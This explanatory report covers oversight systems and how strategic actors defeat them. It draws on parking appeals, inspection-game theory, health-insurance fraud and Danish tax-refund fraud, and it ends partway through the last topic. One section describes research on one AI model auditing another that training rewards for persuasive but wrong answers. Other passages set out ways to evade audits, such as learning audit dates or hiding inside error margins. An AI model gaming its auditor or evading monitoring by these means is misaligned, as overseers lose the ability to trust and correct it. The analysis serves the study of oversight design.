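# Oversight systems that assume disputes are rare, and how strategic actors defeat them

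## Oversight sized for rare and honest disputes

An oversight system finds and corrects wrong decisions, false claims or harmful actions when there are too many cases to examine individually. Tax authorities, health insurers, online platforms and audit firms run such systems, as do companies that build AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Almost none of these organisations has enough staff to check everything, so they examine a few cases or wait for complaints, and they hire enough reviewers to handle the number of problems they expect.

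Managers decide how many people to hire by looking back over past years, seeing that errors and objections were rare, and planning for about the same again. This forecast tends to hold for honest errors, which are unintentional mistakes that don't change in response to how the system checks. But it can fail badly when the trouble comes from a strategic actor, meaning a person, firm or AI system that takes the checking into account when choosing what to do.

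### Three designs

In a spot check, an inspector examines a sample of cases and the institution accepts the rest without looking. On a tram network without barriers, for example, inspectors board a few trams a day and nobody checks tickets on the others.

In sampled or filtered monitoring, software screens cases before people do. A bank's software, for example, scores every card payment as it goes through and flags any that look odd as possibly harmful. An employee then looks at the flagged payment and may phone the customer. Passing a flagged case to a human reviewer is called escalation. Some operators also send their reviewers a random sample of the cases the software let through.

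An appeal queue relies on the people affected to find mistakes. For example, a driver in England who receives a parking penalty owes the money unless he objects in time, first to the council and then to an independent tribunal. This is an accept-unless-disputed rule. Throughout this report, a dispute is any objection that obliges the system to examine a case, and the backlog is the set of disputes that reviewers have received but not yet decided.

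Political scientists have older names for much the same division. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) credits Matthew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz with coining "police-patrol" and "fire-alarm" oversight to describe how the US Congress watches the executive branch. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer looks for problems itself, while in fire-alarm oversight it waits for other people to report them. Spot checks and monitoring are patrols, and the appeal queue is an alarm. An alarm takes less work for the overseer, but the overseer gives up control over how many reports it receives.

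### The staffing rule

To decide how many reviewers an appeal queue needs, a manager multiplies three numbers:

hours of review per year = cases per year × expected dispute rate × hours per dispute

Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year, people dispute 0.1% of them, and each dispute takes two hours to review. The 1,000 disputes take 2,000 hours, about one full-time job. Now suppose a single party with a stake in very many of those decisions disputes 5% of the million. Those 50,000 disputes take 100,000 hours, or about fifty full-time jobs, although the agency's decisions are no worse than before. If the agency keeps its one reviewer, about 49,000 disputes are still waiting at the end of the year.

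The same arithmetic applies to filtered monitoring, with the share of cases that the software flags replacing the dispute rate. Spot checks differ in that the manager chooses the sample size, so nobody outside can overload the inspectors. When a spot check fails, the failure is hard to notice because the workload stays as planned while the sample stops catching existing problems.

The manager knows the first of the three numbers from the agency's own records. Hours per dispute usually change slowly, though the people who file disputes have some influence over them. London Tribunals' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a parking appeal in which the motorist cited seven earlier cases. Five did not exist, and somebody had to spend time looking for them. The adjudicators trace this kind of error to unverified AI research. The dispute rate can change by far the most, since a rate of 0.1% can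 rise a thousandfold before it reaches 100%.

A rate of 0.1% is realistic. Dover District Council issued 12,895 penalty notices in the year to June 2026, and 11 of them went to the tribunal, a little under 0.1%. London's rate is higher, at about 0.5%. Authorities there issued 9,462,185 notices in 2024–25 (Moran, 2025, *Over 9.4m PCNs now issued in London annually*), and the tribunal registered 48,484 appeals.

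These rates are for the last stage of the process, but people object much more often at the start. Bromley Council's *Annual parking services performance report 2024/25* gives 107,453 notices for that London borough and 18,604 informal challenges, about 17%. Bromley issues roughly 1% of London's notices, yet if all those challenges had gone on to the tribunal, they would have equalled 38% of its actual intake from the whole city. The tribunal's caseload is small because most people win, pay or give up earlier, and nothing in the staffing rule guarantees that this will continue.

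### Why the rule works for honest mistakes

The rule works well when motorists are honest. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal, which covers Wales and England outside London, registered 24,357 appeals in 2025–26, down from 24,825 the year before (*Annual Report 2025–26*, 2026). It has a chief adjudicator and 21 part-time adjudicators, closed 72% of its cases within 28 days, and reports no backlog. Its Chief Adjudicator, Caroline Hamilton, writes that motorists often incur penalties through misinformation or error rather than because they simply disregard the rules.

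The details of that caseload fit her description. Appeals about clean air zones, where drivers of older vehicles must pay a charge, fell from 6,010 to 4,701, which the tribunal attributes to motorists' growing knowledge of the schemes. Appeals about moving traffic offences more than doubled, from 852 to 1,963, in a year when 30 more authorities were taking up powers to enforce against them. So the amount of honest error changes with how well informed people are and how many rules are in force, and a tribunal can anticipate changes in both.

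An agency needs little spare capacity if disputes arise independently. If each of a million decisions a year has an independent 0.1% chance of being disputed, the yearly total will average 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. An agency that staffs for 1,100 disputes will cope in practically every year. Under the same model, a year with 50,000 disputes is more than 1,500 standard deviations above the average, so managers who rely on the model won't plan for such a year.

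Real queues vary more than that, because honest objections share causes. London's appeals rose by 15% in 2024–25, many times more than chance would produce if appeals were independent. The number of penalty notices rose by 13.5%, so the dispute rate stayed close to 0.5%. Adjudicators had too few sitting days and decided about 5,300 fewer appeals than came in. London Tribunals acknowledged a longer backlog than in previous years and appointed 18 new adjudicators. Hiring a few more people is the ordinary remedy when a forecast is off by 15%, but a fiftyfold error would require a different institution.

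Sampling has a similar justification. Take an insurer with a million claims a year, of which 2% contain a mistake. That 2% is the base rate, the share of all cases that contain an error or a violation before anyone knows anything about a particular case. At two hours a claim, reading everything would take two million hours. A random sample of 1,000 claims takes 2,000 hours and turns up about 20 mistakes. The standard error of the estimate is

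√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000) ≈ 0.0044,

or 0.44 percentage points, so the insurer can be fairly confident that the true rate lies between about 1.1% and 2.9%. Almost all the mistakes remain uncorrected. But the insurer knows roughly how many there are, can judge whether reducing them is worth the money, and can expect next year to look similar. A clerk who mistypes figures does so just as often in the claims that nobody samples.

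### Rain and the police

That last expectation is the one that fails against an opponent. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, explains why by comparing two decisions. A person without an umbrella wonders whether to go out when it may rain. A driver in a hurry wonders whether to speed when the police may be about. On paper the problems look identical: two choices, two states of the world, four outcomes with a value attached to each. Let p be the chance of rain. Let a and b be the values of going out in the wet and in the dry, and c and d the values of staying in. The person should go out if

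ap + b(1 − p) > cp + d(1 − p).

For rain this is correct, because p is the same whether people go out or stay at home. For the police it is not. Officers have reason to patrol where drivers speed and to relax where nobody does, and drivers have reason to speed where the patrols thin out. The chance of meeting a patrol is therefore no fixed quantity that a driver can look up, like a weather forecast. It comes out of what each side does about the other. Tsebelis calls treating the driver's problem like the walker's the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint in the sand and began to fortify his house. (Tsebelis also derives from the model a surprising result, that heavier penalties reduce patrolling and leave speeding unchanged.)

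A manager who sets staffing by last year's dispute rate commits the Robinson Crusoe fallacy as an enforcer, by treating other people's choices as a fixed probability. People produced that rate under last year's fees, delays and rewards, and some of them can also see the staffing level. They don't need to be cunning to respond to it. Tsebelis argues that the same pattern emerges when members of the public merely compare how obeying and disobeying have turned out for them and repeat whichever went better.

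Not everyone is a strategist, and most motorists before the parking tribunals seem to be what Hamilton takes them for. But the rule can be right about nearly all the parties and still fail because of one. The manager has relied on four assumptions: that the rate is fixed, that cases are independent, that people object only when they have a grievance, and that a wrong case looks wrong.

The rate of disputes stays fixed only while the reward for objecting doesn't grow. When a dispute can win money, the rate depends on how much can be won and the cost of filing. A forecast based on quieter times can be far off, as the US government's was for the arbitration of surprise medical bills.

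Noise complaints at Dublin Airport show how easily complaints can stop being independent. One resident filed 23,431 complaints in 2022, about 90% of the total, according to The Independent's *Local resident files 23,500 complaints about Dublin airport in just one year*. Everyone else filed 2,765. Travel Extra's *Just FIVE people filed 46,197 noise complaints to Dublin airport in 2024* reports that the total had reached 70,939 by 2024, from only 615 people. An analyst at the airport's operator assesses each complaint to see whether the aircraft left its permitted corridor, according to the Irish EPA's *Airport Noise FAQs*. If each assessment took ten minutes (an assumption, for scale), the one resident's complaints in 2022 would have taken about 3,900 hours to assess, and everyone else's about 460.

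Those numbers don't show bad faith. Aircraft do fly over these houses, and *Fury grows over Dublin Airport noise as complaints soar* (Conlon, 2025) reports that a local councillor, James Humphreys, objected to the label "serial complainers" as an attempt to discredit residents' legitimate concerns. A sincere person with enough persistence can push a workload as far above its forecast as a hostile person can. High volume is evidence that the cases are connected, but it is little help in judging whether they have merit.

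The separate assumption that people object only when they have a grievance appears to hold in the parking tribunals. London motorists can appeal for free, even without good cause, yet adjudicators allowed 19,625 appeals in 2024–25, and the authority did not contest 11,105 of those. Adjudicators can award costs against a party who behaves frivolously, vexatiously or wholly unreasonably, and did so in the authorities' favour in 74 cases. There may have been more such appeals, because the authorities asked for costs only 77 times, but 74 is a tiny number compared with 48,484 appeals. A motorist has little to gain from contesting a single penalty if he expects to lose. A firm with thousands of cases may have more to gain, if delay itself is worth money to it or if the other side will settle to avoid the expense of a hearing.

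The remaining assumption, that a wrong case looks wrong, matters most for spot checks and monitoring. Honest mistakes leave traces, such as a total that does not add up or a missing date, because nobody has tried to remove them. Auditors have long dealt with people who do try. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the Malaysian edition of the international standard on fraud, distinguishes fraud from error by intent alone. Auditors are more likely to miss a fraud than an error, and procedures that find errors well may not find frauds, because forgery can hide a false entry and collusion can make false evidence persuasive.

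The international board that writes the standard revised it after "several high-profile corporate failures", according to the IAASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025). The revision applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It requires auditors to make their choice of checks partly unpredictable, because employees who know the usual procedures can more easily hide things. An auditor might arrive at a site unannounced, test accounts normally considered too small to matter, or run software over every transaction and investigate any that stand out.

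## How often to check someone who can choose when to cheat

The simplest way for an auditor to make checks unpredictable is to pick cases at random. How useful a random check is depends on how often the audited party breaks the rules and how much it loses if caught.

### What a sample catches

Suppose an inspector checks a share p of all cases, picks them at random and recognises every violation among them. (Real inspectors miss some, so real figures are lower.) One violation escapes with probability 1 − p. If the same person commits k violations and the inspector picks each case independently, they all escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The detection probability, which is the chance that the inspector finds at least one, is therefore

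1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 2% of cases are checked at random, the chance of catching at least one violation is 2% when someone cheats once, about 64% when they cheat 50 times and about 95% when they cheat 150 times. Random sampling is therefore good at catching repeated cheating, such as a clinic padding its bills every week, but a clinic that submits one very large false bill has a 98% chance of going undetected.

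The insurer that reads 1,000 claims out of a million is in an even weaker position. Its sample is large enough to estimate the rate of honest mistakes to within about a percentage point, but it can still miss most cheats because it covers only 0.1% of claims. A clinic with 50 false claims escapes about 95% of the time, and would have to file about 3,000 false claims to have a 95% chance of being caught.

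A strategic actor who wants €50,000 will therefore try to take it in one claim rather than fifty. The insurer can respond by reading every claim above a certain amount, which pushes the cheat back towards many small claims, where sampling works better. But this works only if the size of the violation is visible before anyone reads the case. That is true of insurance claims, which state an amount, but in a computer program one altered line looks much like any other.

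### How much the violator must stand to lose

Catching people is only part of the purpose of a spot check. The other part is to make cheating a bad bet. Let g be what a violator gains if the inspector misses the violation, and F what the violator loses if the inspector finds it, both compared with behaving honestly. On average a violation brings in

(1 − p)g − pF,

which is zero or less when

p ≥ g/(g + F).

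At a checking rate of 2%, F must be at least 49 times g. Someone who keeps cheating gets away with 49 violations on average before an inspector catches them, so the one loss of F has to cancel 49 gains of g.

| Loss as a multiple of the gain | Lowest checking rate that deters | Claims to read out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 500,000 |
| 4 | 20% | 200,000 |
| 9 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 49 | 2% | 20,000 |
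| 999 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Each claim takes two hours to review, so the insurer's single reviewer has time only for the bottom row of the table. If the law allowed a penalty of four times the gain, the insurer would need about 200 reviewers to deter cheating.

The cheap way to deter cheating is to set a huge penalty and check very rarely. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, trace this advice to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work, but point out that some of the people an inspector finds will have made an honest mistake, so a harsher penalty requires a more careful prosecution. A large penalty therefore makes each case slower and more expensive.

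Penalties also have limits. Statutes set maximum fines, and a person with €10,000 cannot lose €49,000. An employer can dismiss an employee but can rarely do much more, and the owners of a shell company can let it go bankrupt. An AI model has no money, and its developer can only retrain, restrict or withdraw it. Where F is capped, the inspector has to check more often or accept that some cheating will be worth the risk.

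Deterrence depends on the loss people expect in practice, which may be well below the one in the statute. Chiarini and Marzano, who study tax evasion in Italy, conclude that tougher sentences deter only if punishment is certain and the government can enforce it. They add that taxpayers may be counting on an appeal or a discount for settling. If an authority collects a 49-fold penalty from only half the people it catches, and the rest lose nothing, the checking rate needed for deterrence rises from 2% to about 4%.

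Repeated cheating is easier to deter than a single act if finding one violation leads the inspector to the others. Suppose someone cheats 50 times, gaining g each time, and each act has a 2% chance of being checked. The chance that all 50 escape is 36%. If one discovery means repaying everything, an additional fine of about 29g is enough to make the plan unprofitable on average. Deterring a single act that gains 50g would require a fine of 2,450g on top of repayment.

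### The inspection game

These formulas treat the checking rate as fixed. In practice inspectors also react to what they find, which is why Tsebelis treats speeding and policing as a game. The same game can also describe the insurer and a claimant. A false claim is worth €1,000, a check costs €100, and a claimant caught cheating loses €4,000, none of which goes to the insurer. The table gives each side's result in euros.

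| | Honest claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer checks | Insurer −100, claimant 0 | Insurer −100, claimant −4,000 |
| Insurer pays unread | Insurer 0, claimant 0 | Insurer −1,000, claimant +1,000 |

If the insurer checked every claim, nobody would file a false one, and the insurer would spend €100 a claim and find no fraud. If it then stopped checking, everyone would cheat, and it would have to start checking again. The game settles only in a mixed-strategy equilibrium, where each side chooses between its two options at random, with probabilities that leave the other side no reason to change.

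To find it, let p be the share of claims the insurer checks and v the share that are false. Claimants are indifferent between honesty and cheating when

1,000(1 − p) = 4,000p, so p = 20%.

This is the deterrence condition again. The insurer is indifferent between checking and paying unread when the cost of a check equals the expected loss from skipping it:

100 = 1,000v, so v = 10%.

Chiarini and Marzano follow the game theorist John Harsanyi and interpret the proportions as describing many people with slightly different private reasons. Each person makes a definite choice, so nobody has to choose at random, and the other side sees only the overall mix.

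If the claimant's loss rises from €4,000 to €9,000, the checking rate that keeps claimants indifferent falls to 10%, but v remains at 10% because it depends only on the insurer's costs. This is Tsebelis's result. A heavier penalty reduces violations at first, but the police then notice that they are finding fewer and patrol less, and violations return to their old level. Rewards for obeying the law have the same effect in the model. Tsebelis argues that a government has to change the inspectors' payoffs to reduce violations permanently. If the insurer could check a claim for €20 instead of €100, the share of false claims would fall to 2%.

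Tsebelis notes that if the police patrol at any rate below the equilibrium, every driver does better by speeding. Likewise, if the insurer cuts its checking rate from 20% to 15%, every claimant in the model starts to cheat, though a manager might expect to miss only a few more false claims. Real claimants differ in how much they could gain and in how honest they are, so cheating would rise more gradually.

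### The dispute over penalties

Tsebelis restated the result in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), and it drew objections for years. *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990) contains the first objections and a reply in which Tsebelis defended the original analysis. William Bianco thought the game should be repeated. This could matter because an inspector who will meet the same firms every year has a reason to keep checking in a quiet year, to maintain a reputation. Peter Ordeshook alleged technical errors and thought two players were too few. With many violators, for instance, each one's risk of punishment may fall as others join in, which a game with a single driver leaves out.

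Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that the result fails when the policy-maker moves first. Even when both sides move at once, it holds only if the players choose from a few separate options and the change in payoffs is small enough. Claimants in the insurance example can only cheat or not cheat, but real ones can also choose how much to exaggerate, and a heavier penalty might make them exaggerate less. A large enough change in payoffs can also remove the equilibrium. If a check cost more than €1,000, the insurer would never check and every claimant would cheat.

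Others changed the payoffs. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game from research on offending, most of it from the UK, and found that severity may reduce offending after all, though less reliably than incentives for people who obey the law. Chiarini and Marzano take up a tax-evasion game that Corchón published in 1992, in which the inspector's side receives the fine. A taxpayer owes an amount T, and one whom the tax agency catches pays T plus a fine of d times T, all of it to the agency. If an audit costs c, the equilibrium is

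share evading = c/((1 + d)T) and share audited = 1/(1 + d).

If the inspector keeps the fines, a higher fine reduces both how often people cheat and how often the inspector needs to check. In the insurance example, false claims would fall from 10% to 2% if the insurer kept the €4,000 fine, and to 1% if the fine were €9,000. But an inspector who depends on fines for income has a motive to report violations that never happened.

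Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, replied with two more models, one in which each side is unsure of the other's payoffs and one in which both have more than two options. Higher penalties again changed what the police did but not the level of crime. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, thought the general case for using game theory here still held after the commentaries.

Tsebelis's 1989 evidence is indirect. Studies had established that more frequent enforcement reduces crime, but Daniel Nagin's 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences found the evidence too weak to confirm that punishment deters at all. The model predicts no effect, but poor data would produce the same finding. Chiarini and Marzano also report that researchers have more often found an effect from the certainty of punishment than from its severity. So the opponents agree that violators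 respond to the chance of discovery, which is the point that matters most to someone designing an oversight system.

The disagreement is mostly about whether the inspector adjusts. Tsebelis's model is close to the situation of a patrol officer who decides each evening where to go. It doesn't fit an agency whose budget is fixed for the year, so a heavier penalty should deter people during that year. But if the agency bases next year's budget on this year's findings, the fall in violations becomes a reason to cut inspectors, and Tsebelis's cycle happens over a few budgets.

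### One AI model auditing another

The same trade-off can arise when one AI model checks another. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to send an answer for closer examination. They assume that ordinary training gives the solver some extra reward for answers that are persuasive but wrong. They use "incentivized" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely. The penalty is a change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

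Their equilibrium has the same structure as the insurer's. The auditing rate is the solver's extra reward for a bad answer, divided by the gap between what it receives for a good answer and for a bad one that the auditor catches. The share of bad answers depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs:

(cost of a false alarm + cost of an audit)/(reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

Widening the solver's gap therefore makes the auditor check less but doesn't change the share of bad answers. Agarwal and colleagues say that training will not in general settle at this equilibrium, so they propose changing the rewards during training.

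The experiment tested this on programming problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. The solver either wrote code or declined to answer. The auditor either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or let the code pass. After each round of training, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had produced high scores so far. The score was 1 for correct code that the auditor let through, 0.5 for a bug it caught, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a bug it missed.

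Over 80 rounds, the share of all responses that were wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With fixed rewards, or with the solver trained alone, it stayed at about 60%. On 400 problems from a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench, 56.8% of the improved solver's responses were wrong code, compared with 84% for a model trained with a simple right-or-wrong reward. But the improved solver declined to answer far more often. It solved fewer of the LiveCodeBench problems than the right-or-wrong model, and its total score there was lower than the original, untrained model's.

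Each method had only one training run, and part of the improvement comes from not answering. The main comparison is between whole sets of rewards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a heavier penalty on auditing. It is evidence that adjusting the rewards during training can help, but weaker evidence that Tsebelis's result holds for language models.

### Announcing the odds

An inspector can do much better by committing to a checking rate before claimants decide whether to cheat. Suppose the insurer publicly commits to checking a random 20% of claims, or slightly more, whatever it finds. Cheating then no longer pays on average, so claimants who care only about money stay honest. The insurer loses about €20 a claim, the cost of checking one claim in five, compared with an average of €100 from checks and fraud in the original equilibrium.

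Game theorists call this inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) credits the idea to Michael Maschler, who published it in 1966. The inspector checks with almost the same odds as before, and the whole benefit comes from the other side knowing that the odds will not change.

The promise is hard to keep because the checks stop finding anything, and a manager who looks only at results will see €20 a claim spent on nothing. If the other side suspects that the inspector will give in and check less, the commitment will not deter cheating. Von Stengel therefore describes an inspector who uses a roulette wheel, or another device whose odds outsiders can verify, to decide whether to check. A law that fixes the checking rate could serve the same purpose.

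### When the inspections run out

Committing to a rate assumes that the inspector can always make another check, but many inspectors have a fixed number of visits or hours for the year. Von Stengel analyses this case, which comes from arms control. An inspector has m inspections to spread over n periods, and the inspected party can count the visits. The inspected party can commit one violation per period, and the game ends if an inspection coincides with a violation. Even with the best possible random schedule, announced in advance, the inspected party obeys while any inspections remain. It then violates in every remaining period, up to the number of violations it wants.

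For example, suppose an inspector can make one inspection in three months, and the penalty equals the gain from one violation. The best schedule puts the inspection in the first month with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/2. With these odds, violating now is worth no more than waiting. If the other side waits until the inspection is over, it has two free months after a first-month inspection and one after a second-month inspection. It therefore commits 0.75 violations on average, and the inspector catches none.

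For twelve months, von Stengel's formula gives an average of 5.1 violations with one inspection, 2.8 with two, 1.0 with four and 0.3 with six. Heavier penalties lower the average, as one would expect from Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's argument about moving first. With four inspections, a penalty of nine times the gain lowers it from 1.0 to about 0.03. With a heavier penalty, the inspector can deter violations with a smaller chance of inspection each month, so the supply of inspections lasts longer.

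The same thing can happen wherever outsiders can tell that an audit budget is spent. If a review team has used up its hours for the month by the 20th, its record up to that day is a poor guide to the remaining ten days. The inspector could hide how many inspections are left, or keep one in reserve until the last day. Von Stengel suggests another remedy as an extension of the model: fixing the overall frequency of inspections instead of the total number. The agency must then be able to pay for however many checks the random draw produces.

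The inspector can follow this schedule without knowing what happened in the periods nobody checked. The best odds depend on how many periods and inspections remain and on the size of the penalty, but not on how many violations have already succeeded. Von Stengel proves that this holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it.

### Public rates and secret dates

Telling a company how likely an audit is differs from telling it when audits will happen. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tests this difference in a simulation loosely based on the EU's Digital Services Act, under which very large online platforms publish reports on content moderation every six months. A simulated company reports a figure between 0 and 1 in each of twelve rounds, and an auditor compares some of the reports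 with the truth. The simulation runs every combination of five ways of misreporting and five audit policies 30 times.

An auditor who checked every third round caught a company that always overstated its figure by 0.05 on the first audit. A company that knew the audit dates avoided detection under every policy by telling the truth in those rounds and overstating in all the others. Under the every-third-round schedule, it misreported in eight of the twelve rounds. Choosing four audit dates at random made no difference if the auditor then published them.

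One policy audited two scheduled rounds and, if either showed a gap above 0.04, every round after that. Against the company that always overstated, this halved the misreporting in unaudited rounds. The company that knew the dates reported honestly in both scheduled rounds, so the extra audits never began. It misreported in the other ten rounds, more than it did under the plain schedule. An institution that adds staff only after finding trouble has the same weakness.

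When the auditor announced the random method but kept the four dates secret, it caught the company in all 30 runs, whether the company overstated in every round or guessed the dates and told the truth on those. A guess matches all four dates only once in 495 tries, so a company that lies in the other eight rounds is almost always audited in at least one of them. But a company that overstated its figure in only one round would escape two times in three, for the same reason that a clinic gets away with one large false bill.

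Burnat and Davidson attach no payoffs to these behaviours and use invented data, so the results can't indicate what a real company would choose to do. They do show which combinations fail by construction. One of the failures has nothing to do with dates. The auditor allows for sampling error, using a margin of

1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n),

where m is the reported figure and n the number of people it covers. For a figure near 0.5, the margin is about 0.03 with 1,000 people and about 0.10 with 100. A company that cut its sample to 100 could overstate by 0.05 and stay inside the margin, and it passed every audit under four of the five policies. The fifth, which flagged any report covering fewer than 500 people, caught it at the first audit, but would also have flagged an honest company that had only 400 people to report on.

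## Checks that catch mistakes and pass consistent lies

Checking more cases helps only if the check can reveal a violation. If an inspector examines a share p of cases and recognises a share q of the violations among them, the chance of catching any one violation is p × q. A health insurer that runs every claim through software has p = 100%. But if the software tests only codes and prices, q is close to zero for an invented treatment with the right code and a normal price, and the insurer will pay for it.

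US health insurers have long relied on checks that catch mistakes but let consistent lies through. Denmark's tax authority ran similar checks by hand, and paid out about £1.4 billion in refunds it did not owe.

### From the clinic to the payment

Suppose a clinic X-rays a patient's wrist and bills the insurer $150. The bill is an electronic record that lists the patient, the clinic, the date, the price, and codes for the diagnosis and the X-ray. *Fraud in the U.S. Health-Care System* (Sparrow, 2008) follows such bills through the system as it stood that year. Malcolm Sparrow was a detective chief inspector in the British police before he began teaching at Harvard.

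When a clinic bills an insurer for an X-ray, software checks that the policy covers the patient and the treatment, that the price is within the limit and that an X-ray is normal for the diagnosis. If the claim passes, the insurer pays automatically, usually without anyone reading it, and nobody checks whether the patient was ever at the clinic.

Insurers do employ people to examine claims, but few claims reach them.

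| Stage | Claims examined | What the insurer compares |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rules | All | The claim with rules on codes, prices and coverage |
| Medical review before payment | Those the rules pick out | The claim with normal medical practice |
| Review 6 to 18 months after payment | A sample from providers with unusual billing | The claim with records the provider sends in |
| Special investigation unit | Cases that colleagues refer | The claim with whatever investigators find out |

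The rules determine which claims the medical reviewers see, so a false claim that satisfies the rules never reaches them. Reviewers who check claims after payment request medical records from the provider, allow up to 90 days for a reply and treat whatever arrives as genuine. A cheating provider therefore has to submit a false claim and then false records that match it.

Making false records consistent need not be hard. Sparrow's *Automation Fosters Health Care Fraud* (1996) describes a New York medical centre whose computers produced false claims together with matching medical charts. Between 1980 and 1987, it billed Medicaid, the public insurance for poor people, for close to 400,000 visits that never took place. The special investigation units might uncover such a scheme because they employ former police officers, but they are tiny and mostly wait for referrals from colleagues who are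 looking for something other than fraud.

### Designed for honest doctors

According to Sparrow, insurers built these systems for honest doctors who are overworked and make mistakes. The rules are good at catching a wrong code or an excessive charge from a doctor who really did take the X-ray. But the designers assumed that the X-ray happened, so cheats, as Sparrow wrote in 1996, "are free to lie, provided they bill correctly".

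Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem, because a false claim can contain the same codes, dates and prices as a true one. A suspicious pattern across many claims sometimes reveals fraud. Otherwise, the insurer has to ask someone outside the transaction, such as the patient or the referring doctor.

Reliable processing even helps the cheat. Honest clinics want identical claims treated identically, and insurers run quality controls to ensure this. But a cheat whose false claim goes through can expect the insurer to pay 10,000 similar ones. This is why Sparrow says that "fraud works best when claims processing works perfectly". Automation also removed the clerks who handled paper claims and could notice an absurd claim, or two that looked strangely alike, without being told what to look for.

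Most of the losses then go unnoticed. Someone who uses a stolen credit card leaves a charge on the owner's statement, and the owner has good reason to complain. A patient whose insurer pays for an X-ray that was never taken may never hear of it. The insurer finds few cases, concludes that fraud is rare and spends little looking for it, so it goes on finding few cases. Official error rates do not correct this impression, because they mostly leave out fraud.

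Sparrow says that a dollar spent on control typically saves $10 or more, and blames the low spending on the way insurers divide responsibility. One official answers for fast, cheap processing and another for fraud. Faster processing produces savings that anyone can calculate, while nobody can be sure how much fraud a control has prevented. In Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, the law also separates the two sums: a trust fund pays the claims, and general taxation pays for processing and checking them. A manager who hires an investigator uses up the processing budget to save money in the trust fund. (The figure of $10 is probably an average over the most promising cases, so an insurer that doubled its spending should expect less from the second half.)

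Changing how insurers pay changes the form that fraud takes. Some US insurers switched from paying for each treatment to paying a fixed monthly amount per patient, which many officials expected to eliminate fraud. The switch removed the reason to bill for treatments that never happened, but it let dishonest organisations profit by refusing to treat patients, which Sparrow describes as more dangerous for patients and harder to detect.

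Sparrow's account is old, and US authorities now watch billing patterns more closely. In June 2025 the US Department of Justice announced charges against members of an international group that it accused of billing Medicare for $10.6 billion of urinary catheters and other equipment. Prosecutors alleged that the group bought dozens of medical supply companies and used the stolen identities of more than a million Americans. The department's data analysts noticed the abnormal billing, and Medicare stopped all but about $41 million of the $4.45 billion it had been due to pay. So analyzing many claims together can catch what checking each claim separately misses. It works best on large, hasty schemes, because a clinic that adds a few imaginary X-rays to its real ones every week produces no sudden jump in billing.

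### What a rejection notice teaches

When the software rejects a claim, it sends the clinic an explanation. If the clinic billed for an X-ray of the left wrist with a diagnosis code for the right one, its staff can correct the code and the insurer pays what it owes. Without the explanation, honest clinics would have to guess what was wrong, phone the insurer or give up on money they had earned.

A cheat learns from the same notice what the system can detect. Auto-rejection carries no penalty, so the cheat can try again the next day. Nobody at the insurer learns anything from the attempt, because the software handles the rejection without involving a person.

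Sparrow gives the example of claims for dead patients. The inspector general of the US health department found that Medicare had paid $20.6 million in 1997 for services dated after the patient's death. A minority had an innocent explanation, such as a wheelchair rental that nobody had cancelled, but many were for new treatments that began more than a month after the patient died. The inspector general recommended feeding death records into the claims software so that it would reject these claims.

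Sparrow asks how anyone came to submit claims for dead patients. One likely source is a cheat working through a stolen list of patients, a few of whom have died. If the software rejects those few claims and explains why, the cheat can drop the names most likely to expose the scheme, while Medicare pays for all the others. Sparrow supposes, for illustration, that 1% of the names on such a list belong to people who could not have received treatment. The false claims would then total about 100 times the visible ones, or roughly $2 billion for 1997. Sparrow admits there is no empirical evidence for the size of these schemes, and the estimate depends entirely on the assumed 1%.

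Sparrow wants insurers that receive a claim for treating a dead patient to stop all payments to the sender and investigate the business. An honest clinic that had mistyped a patient number would lose its income too. To limit the damage, insurers could continue to explain errors that honest clinics often make, such as a wrong code, and have a person review claims with no obvious innocent explanation before replying.

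### Refunds for shares that nobody had

The Danish refunds involved far fewer but much larger claims. The details come from the High Court's 2025 judgment in *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP*, a civil case that the Danish Customs and Tax Administration, then called SKAT, brought in London.

When a Danish company declared a dividend of DKK 100, it paid DKK 27 to SKAT as withholding tax and the remaining DKK 73 to its shareholders. Denmark had agreed by treaty not to tax certain foreign shareholders, including US pension funds. A US pension fund that owned Danish shares could therefore ask SKAT to refund the DKK 27.

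Between August 2012 and July 2015, SKAT, the Danish tax authority, received 4,170 dividend tax refund claims for people and companies that had agreed to buy Danish shares but never owned any. The sellers had no shares to deliver. Each buyer made the agreement on the day the issuing company declared its dividend, for delivery after the date that determined who would receive it. Traders call such a purchase cum-ex.

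All the parties had accounts with the same custodian, a firm that holds shares for its clients. In the simplest version, the seller owed the buyer a million shares and borrowed them from a lender. The lender borrowed them from the buyer, who was lending out the same shares the seller was about to deliver. The custodian recorded all three transfers together, so each account gained and lost a million shares and ended with none. No actual shares moved. The judge, Mr Justice Andrew Baker, remarked that a contract to buy Carlsberg shares is not itself a shareholding.

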